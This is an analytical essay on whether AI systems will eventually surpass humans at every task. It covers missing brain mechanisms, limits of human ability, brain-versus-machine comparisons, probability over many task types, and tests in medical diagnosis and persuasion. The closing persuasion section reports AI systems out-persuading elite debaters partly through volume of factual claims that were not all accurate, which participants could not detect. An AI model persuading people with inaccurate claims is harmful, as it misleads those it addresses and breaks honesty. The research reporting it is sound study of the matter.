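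Critics often list things that brains have and AI lacks without asking whether AI needs them. *Why Brains Beat AI*, by a writer who admits to being far from an expert in AI engineering, notes that an introductory neuroscience textbook describes hundreds of mechanisms, of which AI mostly uses one, the connections between neurons. Brains also have elaborate dendrites and keep rewiring themselves. Lacking these mechanisms could well slow AI down, which is all the essay claims. But a list of missing mechanisms does not show that any of them is necessary, or that engineers could not copy the ones that are.

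Today a special feature of the human brain would look the same as one that is merely missing from current machines, because in both cases people can do something that machines can't. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether anyone can write down the steps the feature carries out, since a computer could in principle carry out the same steps. Four candidates have had a lot of attention in the past two years, and all of them look like missing features.

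### Learning continuously

Developers normally freeze a language model's weights when they release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos notes on his body because he can't form new memories. Changing the weights during use risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned before. Researchers noticed this in 1989 and still have not fully solved it. Google's Nested Learning method makes some parts of a network change quickly and others hardly at all. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the method does not resolve forgetting. He also said people trust a system partly because it works the same way from day to day. Developers therefore have a reason to keep weights frozen even if they learn to update them safely.

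A system can also learn without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning as an update

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e),

where θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and e is its latest experience. In current agents θ stays fixed and only s changes.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures this kind of learning with an obscure board game. A model plays ten times and may keep notes, and only the better of its last two games counts. Epoch AI compares this score with the model's score when it plays only twice. In July 2026, the extra practice made no clear difference or even made models worse. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more of the game's 21 objectives after practice, and other leading models two or three more. GPT-6 Astra now scores better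 on average than the median person in Epoch AI's human trial. However, playing 18 games instead of ten made little difference to models, whereas people can take dozens of games to master it.

Work that builds on earlier work is harder for AI systems. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 professional tasks, each a series of five assignments in which the later ones draw on the earlier. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The scoring is a harsh measure of learning, because an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist to pass an assignment, and failing one assignment means failing the rest of the series. An agent may also fail because an assignment is difficult, not because it forgot earlier work. Still, these agents often could not build on what they had done before, and a new employee with that problem would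 not keep the job for long.

### Learning from few examples

Language models need far more examples than people do. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, estimates that during training they learn a millionth as efficiently as a person. It also gives the optimists' reply that developers train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions, so what matters is how quickly it learns within a session. If a model could hold six months of work in its context, it might learn a job as a new employee does, with no change to its weights.

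The AI researcher François Chollet (2026) designed a test of this, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The scoring made the gap look wider than it was. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score squares a player's efficiency relative to people, so a system that solves a game slowly gets little credit.

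The gap closed within months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by November three developers had systems scoring above 97%. Several smaller models still scored below 6%, including one that had scored 96.5% on the first ARC test.

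The best systems can now learn some new things from very little experience. But the games are small and follow fixed rules, and developers can let a model practise on thousands of similar ones. The June essay argues that progress is slower where this kind of practice is difficult. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming problem at once, but they can't all practise buying the same item from Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. People often learn such things in a few attempts, and nobody has shown that machines can do so in general.

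### Explicit memory

People can remember a single conversation for years. Psychologists call memory for facts and events explicit memory, and distinguish it from implicit memory, which includes habits and skills such as riding a bicycle. Explicit memory depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and can form after one experience, while implicit memory usually needs repetition.

Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that language models have only implicit memory. They learn gradually, by correcting errors over huge numbers of examples, and they store what they learn across the whole network. Park thinks that long-term planning, logical reasoning and knowing what one does not know rely heavily on explicit memory, and that general AI will therefore need an artificial version of it.

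Park specifies what that version would have to do. It takes in a representation of the present experience, E, and the current state of memory, M, and produces a change to the memory, ΔM, and a recalled representation, Y. It converts each experience into a code in which only a few elements are active, so that similar experiences do not get mixed up. It then strengthens the links between elements that were active together. If A is the table of those links, a partial reminder S retrieves the rest through

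S_retrieved = σ(A·S_partial),

where σ keeps only the most strongly activated elements. The word "summer" might activate the elements for beach, sand and waves in this way. The system must store an experience after a single exposure, and it must weaken old links to make room for new ones.

An ordinary computer can carry out each of these steps. Park also accepts substrate independence, so if the paper is right, AI lacks explicit memory and engineers have a plan for building it.

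It may not even be necessary. Park writes that solving abstract logical problems from statistical habit alone would be nearly impossible, yet language models now solve very hard ones. Park attributes their success to the scale of their training and to a method of adjusting weights that is too resource-intensive for any brain. Park proposes a stricter test, in which developers would train a model without any multiplication problems, then give it only addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it could multiply. The result would be good evidence about how the model works. But premise 3 is about performance, and a model that multiplies correctly satisfies it whichever kind of memory the model uses.

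AI systems can already retain some of what they learn in memory outside their weights. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. But such systems are still clumsy. An audit of Epoch AI's board game test found agents that filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Park gives a thousand-page book and a year-long project as examples of what still requires explicit memory, and the results of *Continual Learning Exam* suggest that current systems are weakest on long projects.

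### An undiscovered learning algorithm

Byrnes believes that something more basic is missing. In his view, the cortex runs a single, fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, and language models will never reach superhuman general intelligence without it. He points out that the brain's design has to fit in a rather small genome, and that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, and a person can learn to operate a new kind of robot by remote control without anyone redesigning their brain.

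Byrnes argues that the algorithm may exist even though nobody has found it, because simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time, even with a lot of money at stake. Suitcases, for example, went without wheels for decades. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. It turned out to be a good example, because the hypothesis was proved in November 2026. But the proof was found with AI, which counts against his claim that language models would be no more than a helpful research tool, like a search engine, in discovering the new algorithm.

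The cortex proves that a physical system can learn as people do, but not that the method is simple or that it would run on a single gaming computer, as Byrnes guesses. His prediction that language models will stall has also become harder to defend as they have learned to master unfamiliar games. Nobody has yet announced the algorithm he describes, so any gap between known algorithms and the cortex's is as wide as it was in 2025.

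If Byrnes is right, today's methods won't be enough for machines to surpass people, but the argument that machines eventually will becomes stronger. He expects that once researchers find the algorithm, they will need at most about 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence.

### Who has to prove what?

Some people reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever believes in a special feature. The philosopher Deborah Brown, in *You look but do not find*, says the same of existence claims in general. For example, people who think superintelligent extraterrestrials are probable enough to take seriously have to give reasons, and the rest of us do not have to disprove the claim.

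This is a sensible rule for a debate but a poor basis for a prediction. *On the Absence of Evidence* (Tuzet, 2015) explains that missing evidence in a trial can either make a claim less plausible or trigger a presumption about what the court should treat as true. A court that acquits for lack of evidence has not shown that the defendant is innocent. Likewise, a presumption against special features does not make them less likely to exist. Anyone who predicts that machines will surpass people at *every* task is also making a very strong claim, and so also bears a burden of proof.

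The failure of arguments can count as evidence, however. Eva (2017) shows that under certain conditions the lack of a good argument for a hypothesis is a good argument against it. The relevant condition here is that people would probably have found a good argument if the hypothesis were true. Able philosophers and mathematicians have tried for more than sixty years to prove that machines must fall short of people, and their best-known attempts have serious gaps. This is a modest reason to think that machines need not fall short. The reason would be stronger if people could discover any special feature by argument.

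### Things that machines would never do

Another common argument generalizes from past mistakes. In 1950 Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. Machines now do all three to some degree. The time between such a claim and its refutation has become very short. In July 2026 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still presented ARC-AGI-3 as the test that had stopped an AI that seemed able to do anything, and by November the best systems had almost completed it. If people have been wrong so often about what machines can't do, they are probably wrong about the abilities that remain.

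This record is weaker evidence than it looks. A claim that machines will *never* do something can be refuted but never conclusively confirmed, so any list of settled cases will contain only tasks that machines have learned to do. The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses a similar problem about fishing. If a net's holes let through every fish shorter than ten inches, the catch will contain only longer fish even if half the fish in the lake are short, so it is poor evidence that the lake has no short ones. Similarly, if exactly one human ability depended on a special feature, machines could still acquire all the others one by one, and the record so far would look the same.

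People are also more likely to remember confident predictions that failed than dull ones that held up, and developers concentrate on abilities they can test and train cheaply. A fair count would start from a list fixed in advance and include every item that machines still can't do. Turing's list comes close, but some of its items, such as enjoying strawberries and cream, are about experience rather than performance.

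Even a perfect record on a fair list would give only limited support to a claim about every task. If machines have acquired all n abilities on a list, and we began with no idea how often they succeed, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that they will also acquire all of the next m at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 20 successes out of 20, the chance of one more is 21/22, or about 95%, but the chance of 20 more in a row is 21/41, or about 51%. The rule unrealistically treats abilities as random draws from the same pool, when a single advance can bring many abilities at once and the hardest ones tend to come last. But it illustrates why past successes are a much better reason to expect machines to acquire the next ability than every remaining one.

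## Whether human ability is a ceiling, and whether the claim holds for every task

Premise 4 is that people have not reached a ceiling at any task. If it is false, machines cannot surpass people at every task, even if no human ability depends on a special feature.

### The extension argument

Chalmers argued that the method that first produces a machine as intelligent as a person will probably soon produce a more intelligent one. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent systems.

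1. If there is AI of human level, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produced it, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

The second and third steps follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends on the first.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method does not produce greater intelligence. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but as Chalmers remarks, getting better at reproduction does not make the children geniuses. Brain emulation has the same problem, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising. Programmers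 can improve almost any program, and they can give a learning system a better algorithm or more to learn from.

Today's AI systems come from machine learning, which supports the first step. Pre-training on human writing resembles emulation, but reinforcement learning need not aim at human work. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that systems with a well-defined objective can pass the human level through self-play or search, without imitating anyone. So current methods are most clearly extendible where a computer can check the results, and less clearly so for tasks that people must judge, such as writing a great novel. Even there, people can often recognise better work than they could produce.

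Diminishing returns would limit how far machines get ahead of people, but wouldn't stop them from getting ahead. Suppose the first improvement past human level is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Machines would keep improving forever but never be more than about 21% better than people. That would not be an intelligence explosion, but it would satisfy premise 4.

### Could people already be at the limit?

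In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium, Kelly asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argued that no other physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence probably has a limit too, and that nobody has shown the limit is far above us.

Intelligence probably has an upper limit. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) discussed a formal measure of intelligence that gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1. The score is the agent's expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines can only approximate it. Nobody knows where people are on this scale. Hutter doubted that they are near the top but could not rule it out.

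Chalmers replied that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently arrived at an upper bound. The human brain has tripled in volume in about 2.5 million years (Hofman, 2014, *Evolution of the human brain*), and nothing suggests that the best possible mind needs a brain of exactly this size. People also differ greatly in ability, so at most tasks nearly everyone is below the limit even if the best person has reached it.

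A more cautious objection is that people are at a local maximum, meaning that every small change to the human design would make it worse, although much better designs exist. Evolution can get stuck at such a point because it has to alter living animals a little at a time. Engineers can start again with a different design, a move Chalmers calls "hill-leaping".

Engineers may also get stuck well below any ultimate limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may use computing power much less efficiently than some other algorithm would. If neural networks on silicon peaked just below the best people, premise 4 would still be true, but engineers would have to find another kind of hardware or algorithm. Premise 5 covers whether they would.

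### Brains and machines compared

Physical comparisons give a more direct reason to expect that abilities above the human level are possible. Hofman reports that the brain can support an average firing rate of only about seven impulses a second across its nerve fibres. Single neurons can fire much faster in bursts, but the brain couldn't supply enough energy for all of them to do so at once. By comparison, an ordinary computer processor runs at billions of clock cycles a second.

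Signals also travel slowly in the brain. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about the intelligence explosion, gives their top speed as 75 metres a second, about a four-millionth of the speed possible in machines. At that speed, a signal takes two milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so the parts of a city-sized machine could communicate as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

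| | Human brain | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of basic steps | About 7 impulses a second on average, at most | Billions of clock cycles a second |
| Signal speed | Up to 75 metres a second | Up to the speed of light |
| Size | About 1.4 litres | As large as a building, or larger |
| Power | About 15 watts | Much more for comparable work |
| Storage | Estimates from 1.25 to 10,000 terabytes | Engineers can add more |
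| Copying | Each person has to learn from the beginning | As easy as copying a file |

The brain is far more energy-efficient, running on 15 watts, which would barely power a dim light bulb. The storage comparison is the least certain. Hofman cites an estimate of 1.25 terabytes, while the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich calculated that storing the strengths of all the connections in his brain simulation would take 10,000 terabytes. Most of this storage is not available for deliberate thought. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) puts the capacity of working memory at 10 to 50 bits a second. It also notes that no physical law prevents anyone from building a system with far more computing power and intelligence than a human brain.

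Being easy to copy may give machines a bigger advantage than speed. A surgeon's skill is lost when the surgeon dies, and each student needs years to acquire it again. Hutter expects that once a machine has learned something, copies of it will need only memory to store them and computing power to run them. Machines could also combine what they have learned, whereas people can pass on their skills only slowly and in part.

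### How much computation does a brain perform?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain, drawing on consultations with more than 30 experts. The estimate is in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, a computer does each second.

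One way to estimate how much computation it would take to match the brain is to count the arithmetic needed to model its mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Another is to start with a part whose job computers can already do approximately, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain. A third uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 15 watts can erase at most about 5 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation in the brain erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of operations it can perform each second.

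Carlsmith found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible for matching the human brain. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 was required. In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would have reached 10^15. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could do 4 × 10^17, enough for 400 brains at 10^15 each.

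These figures are very rough, and Carlsmith says the science is far from settled. They also count only arithmetic. A computer also needs enough memory, data transfer fast enough to keep its processors busy and, above all, the right software. Training usually takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image classifier needed about 10^10 operations to label a picture but about 10^19 to learn how, a billion times as many. The estimates therefore leave open whether anyone can build a machine that matches people, but they make it unlikely that the brain's computing power is out of reach.

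### Why brains cannot simply grow

Hofman argues that a brain with more neurons than ours could be more intelligent, but only up to a point, because wiring takes up a growing share of larger brains. If every unit in a network connects to every other, U units need U(U − 1) connections, so 10 units need 90 and 100 units need 9,900. Brains need fewer because each unit connects to only some of the others. Even so, long-distance wiring takes up about 9% of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and 35% in a human, and Hofman's model predicts about half in a primate with a three-litre brain. Signals also take longer to travel through a larger brain.

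Hofman calculates that a human-type brain would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3.5 litres, two to three times its present size, and would become less efficient beyond that. According to another model he cites, the human brain performs 20 to 30% below the best possible level, which it would reach at about twice its current volume. Hofman thinks energy would not limit brain size until the brain was at least ten times its present size, and that childbirth is unlikely to set the limit either. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, by contrast, lists the size of the birth canal among the accidents that fixed human intelligence where it is.

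These models assume that larger brains would keep the same basic design, so they can't show what a different design could do. But if they are roughly right, human brains are close to the limit for their design, with some room for improvement even in living tissue. Wiring also limits machines, but their signals travel much faster, so they can grow far larger before the delays matter.

### Why faster is not always better

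Faster parts do not necessarily make a machine perform better. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however much we speed up its thinking. The dog lacks the right methods, and thinking faster would not supply them. Chalmers also does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence.

Speed helps a system that already has good methods. A chess player who can spend a week on each move will usually beat an equally good one who has a minute. But Hutter points out that there may be a limit to how much anyone can conclude from a fixed amount of information, beyond which more thinking achieves nothing. Some algorithms keep improving with more computing power, while others level off below the best possible answer.

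Often the missing information has to come from experiments. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. If a drug trial takes five years, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than everyone else still has to wait five years for the result. Waiting shrinks a machine's lead but doesn't hold the machine to the human level, because human scientists have to wait too. A machine could still choose better experiments or learn more from each one.

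### The comparison with chimpanzees

People often say that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. *Plenty of Room Above Us* similarly describes the difference between Einstein and a village idiot as tiny compared with the difference between the village idiot and a mouse. If a modest change to an ape's brain led to physics and cities, another such change might lead to something as far beyond us as those are beyond apes.

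In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that this leap cannot happen twice. In his view, humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology. Chimpanzees have no physics, while humans have a physics that predicts the motion of the planets very accurately. A future mind could improve those predictions, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some. Vinding adds that early humans probably had about the same potential as people today, so most of the leap came from thousands of years of culture rather than from a change in individual brains.

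Vinding also uses chess to argue that human abilities cover a wide range. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict the results of their games. A beginner is rated about 300, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3600. The best human is therefore about 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below a perfect player. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997, and had about a million times more computing power by the end.

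However, chess may exaggerate how close people are to the limit of ability, because there is a highest possible standard of play. Elo ratings depend on results, and even a perfect player can only win the games that can be won. Science and engineering have no obvious equivalent of perfect play. A 700-point gap is also large in practice, since the weaker player can expect to score only about 1.5%. Machines can surpass people at chess by beating them, even if people can understand how the machines play.

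Vinding's account of the first leap also suggests how a second might happen. If humans got ahead by sharing knowledge between brains, then machines that can copy everything they have learned might get ahead in the same way. Vinding would probably call this an improvement in degree, since people already share knowledge. But premise 4 requires only that machines can do better than people, so a series of ordinary improvements would be enough even if he is right that no second leap is coming. The chimpanzee comparison is rather weak evidence that the lead could be very large.

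### Are people general?

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people greatly overestimate how general their minds are because they rarely notice the tasks they cannot do. It quotes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. LeCun thinks that if a surgeon reconnected the fibres in a random order, even in infancy, the person would never learn to see as well as other people. A program that made no assumptions about which points were neighbours would learn from the scrambled picture as easily as from the original.

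People can find fairly short routes through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. AI systems can estimate a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina, a skill people did not have.

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues make the same point about chess. Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but he is bad at chess by the standard of computers. They conclude that people are specialists in what their ancestors needed to survive. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

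For premise 4, the brain's actual limits matter more than what it could do with unlimited resources. If human abilities are specialised, people are probably far from the best possible performance at tasks that evolution never selected for, such as mathematics. By the same reasoning, they are more likely to be close to the limit at tasks evolution did select for, such as moving through rough country, handling objects and reading faces. The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly being flooded by computers, with arithmetic in the lowlands and those evolved skills on the peaks. In his picture, the water takes longer to reach the peaks but eventually covers them too.

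### One machine or many specialists?

If people are specialists, machines may have to be specialists too. Kelly thinks that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each task worse than a mind built for that task. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, and cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. They expect that a system trained both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would do each job worse than a specialist.

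The theorem gives this conclusion only limited support. It averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas real tasks have patterns. Yampolskiy points out that a single system can also contain many methods and choose between them, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a system with specialised parts could match the specialists. A general system that loses to specialised machines may still beat every person. And if the claim means that for each task *some* AI system outdoes the best individual, a collection of specialists would be enough.

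The critics of generality do not dispute premise 4. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do. This goal would make little sense if human ability were a ceiling.

Kelly also objects that intelligence is not a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could, but nobody would call it smarter than a person. He therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. This is a good reason to compare people and machines task by task, as the claim that AI will surpass humans at every task already does. But it also means we can't assume that a machine that has surpassed people at one task will surpass them at the rest.

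In Chalmers's argument, G is an ability that improves itself, such as the ability to program AI systems, and H is some other ability we care about. A large increase in G leads to a large increase in H only if the two are connected. The connection can be loose, as long as a high enough G makes any given level of H reachable. It can also be indirect, since a brilliant programmer of AI systems who has no talent for comedy may be able to build a system that has it. Chalmers expects many abilities to be connected to G in this way, but calls the extent of these correlations an open question. To show that machines will surpass people at *every* task, someone would need to show that the connection exists for every H.

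### Tasks with a ceiling that people have reached

Taken literally, the claim is false for a few tasks. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if both sides play well, and an attentive adult can play it perfectly, so a machine can equal that adult but never do better. Hutter uses the game to show that in a simple enough world there is a best way to behave, which extra intelligence can't improve on. Chess also has a best way to play, but finding it would take so much computation that players can keep improving without reaching it.

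Chance sets another kind of ceiling. Nobody can correctly predict the tosses of a fair coin more than half the time in the long run. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best strategy is to always guess heads, which is right 60% of the time. Someone who guesses heads on only 60% of tosses, to match the coin, will be right just 52% of the time. An AI could do better than that person, but not better than someone who always guesses heads. Forecasting elections or share prices may have a similar ceiling, but nobody knows exactly where it is or how close the best people have come to it.

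These cases barely weaken the argument, because people have no advantage in them. But where people have reached the ceiling, "surpass" has to be changed to "match or surpass". A machine may also do such a task faster or more cheaply, but counting that as surpassing people makes speed or cost part of the task.

### Tasks that require a human

Some tasks require a human by definition. A machine that runs a marathon faster than any person still does not set the human record. Yampolskiy opens his paper with the novelist Robert Heinlein's list of things a human being should be able to do. Some, such as setting a bone or programming a computer, have results we can judge without knowing who did the work, but "die gallantly" requires someone who can die.

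"Comfort the dying" could belong to either group. If the goal is to make the patient less afraid, a machine might do it better than most people. If the patient wants the company of another mortal being, a machine can't provide that, however well it talks. Such preferences may keep people in some jobs as long as jobs exist. But they concern who performs the task rather than how well it is done, so they don't depend on a special feature of the brain.

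In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman", arguing that a machine without consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence does not become more than human by solving problems faster. This is a fair objection to the word, but it does not contradict a claim about performance. It would if some tasks, such as giving wise moral advice, could be done well only by someone with those qualities. To establish that, Vallor would need to show that the advice itself, and not just its source, would be worse.

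The claim that AI will surpass humans at every task becomes impossible to refute if its defenders excuse each failure by saying that the task requires a human. One safeguard is to count the machine as having failed if people would still object to its work when they could not tell who had done it.

### Individuals or groups?

The Conversation argued in February 2026 that comparing AI with individual people is a mistake because human intelligence is collective. Every scientist relies on a shared language, institutions and the work of earlier generations, and groups can outperform even their cleverest members. Yampolskiy likewise thought that all the AI abilities of 2020 combined would outperform any one person on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole.

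That is a reasonable standard for tasks such as running a country, but The Conversation compares groups of people with machines working alone, and developers can group machines too. Hutter warns that larger groups do not reliably make better decisions, which applies to both people and machines. Machines may have an advantage in groups because copies of the same system can exchange information quickly and in full.

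The comparison also makes sense only if the human groups don't use AI. A company that uses AI can give it any task that AI does better, so the company never has to do much worse than AI alone, even if AI has surpassed the people in it.

### What if there are 1,000 kinds of task?

Tasks that have a ceiling or require a human are exceptions we can identify in advance. There may be others that nobody has noticed. Suppose that, leaving the known exceptions aside, there are 1,000 kinds of task, and each has a 0.1% chance of resisting machines for good. If the chances are independent, the probability that no task resists is

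0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If there are 1,000 kinds of task and the outcomes are independent, someone could be 99.9% sure that AI will eventually surpass humans at each one and still think it more likely than not that AI will fall short on at least one. The result depends heavily on the chance of falling short on each kind of task. With a 0.01% chance, the probability that AI surpasses humans at all of them is about 90%, and with a 1% chance it is about 0.004%.

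The chances of AI surpassing humans at each task are probably not independent, though. All human abilities come from the same kind of brain, and a single advance in machine learning can improve performance at hundreds of tasks. If AI succeeds or fails at whole groups of tasks together, there are fewer separate chances for it to fail.

| How the 1,000 tasks are related | Probability that none resists | Average number that resist |
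|---|---|---|
| All independent | 37% | 1 |
| 100 groups of 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 99% | 1 |
| All stand or fall together | 99.9% | 1 |

Correlation makes it more likely that machines succeed at every task, without changing the average number of exceptions. In the last row, machines have a 0.1% chance of failing at all 1,000 tasks, so exceptions are less likely to occur, but there are many more of them when they do.

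Tasks that people do by reading and writing have a lot in common, so machines that can do most of them will probably learn the rest. Success at those tasks is weaker evidence that machines will learn nursing or carpentry, which also require a body and are harder to practise in simulation.

It is much safer to claim that machines can surpass people at *nearly* every task. Suppose that each of 1,000 kinds of task has a 0.1% chance of being one at which machines can't surpass people. Even if all these chances are independent, the probability that there are no more than five such kinds is about 99.9%. Someone who accepts these odds should therefore be almost certain of the weaker claim, but can be confident about *every* task only if the tasks are strongly related.

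## Tests of AI systems against people

The most direct way to find out whether machines can match people at a task is to test both on it. If the machine does better, the task doesn't require anything special in the human brain. It matters who the people are and what help they have, because the claim that AI will surpass humans is about the best person at each task rather than the average person.

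### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. It starts with a patient's initial complaint, then asks questions and orders tests while the simulated doctors debate possible diagnoses. King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that an early version had solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A group of 21 physicians solved 20%. But the physicians had to work without textbooks or colleagues, which doctors rely on in practice, as Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors*.

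In October 2026 Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* on a fairer comparison, in which the physicians could look things up. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results. On 304 of the journal's cases, the system was right 83.2% of the time and the physicians 36.1%. On 325 more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The system's tests also cost a third to a half as much as the physicians' tests.

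The physicians were general practitioners and internists working alone. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this complex, and the study included neither. So AI can beat a generalist with a reference library at this exercise, but nobody knows how it would compare with a leading specialist in that specialist's own field.

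Most of the system's ability came from its language model. GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9% of the journal cases right at an estimated cost of $8,400 a case. Adding the simulated panel raised accuracy by only about four percentage points, though it saved about $3,000. The panel helped a weaker model more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. OpenAI did not build GPT-5 specifically for medicine, so a general system beat trained professionals here with little specialised help.

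Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that the emergency cases come from the records of patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, which many emergency room patients lack. When clinicians reviewed 71 cases, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If errors are as common in the other records, the researchers will have marked some correct answers wrong, for both the doctors and the AI. If a record did not contain the answer to a question, the software that played the patient could supply a result that nobody had measured. Neither the doctors nor the AI examined a living person. Microsoft plans to test the system on consenting patients at a hospital in Boston, alongside their usual care.

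### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against much stronger human opponents. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the control conversations did.

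| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid preparation in all | 9.7 |

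The debaters included four world champions, had picked the topics themselves and could win £1,000. For coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the first two of the four experiments, the AI systems averaged 13.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 people who did the persuading in those experiments, and the best reached 9.9 points.

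The AI won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. Whether the AI surpassed them therefore depends on whether speed is part of the task, as it is in a text chat. In a spoken conversation, nobody could take in 294 words in a second, so the AI might lose its lead, although it would still match some of the best debaters in the world.

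A persuader's effect depended closely on how many checkable factual claims it made. The AI made about 37 per conversation, or 12 when limited to human speed. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups of persuaders, but the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Someone who thinks good persuasion has to be honest would score this task differently.

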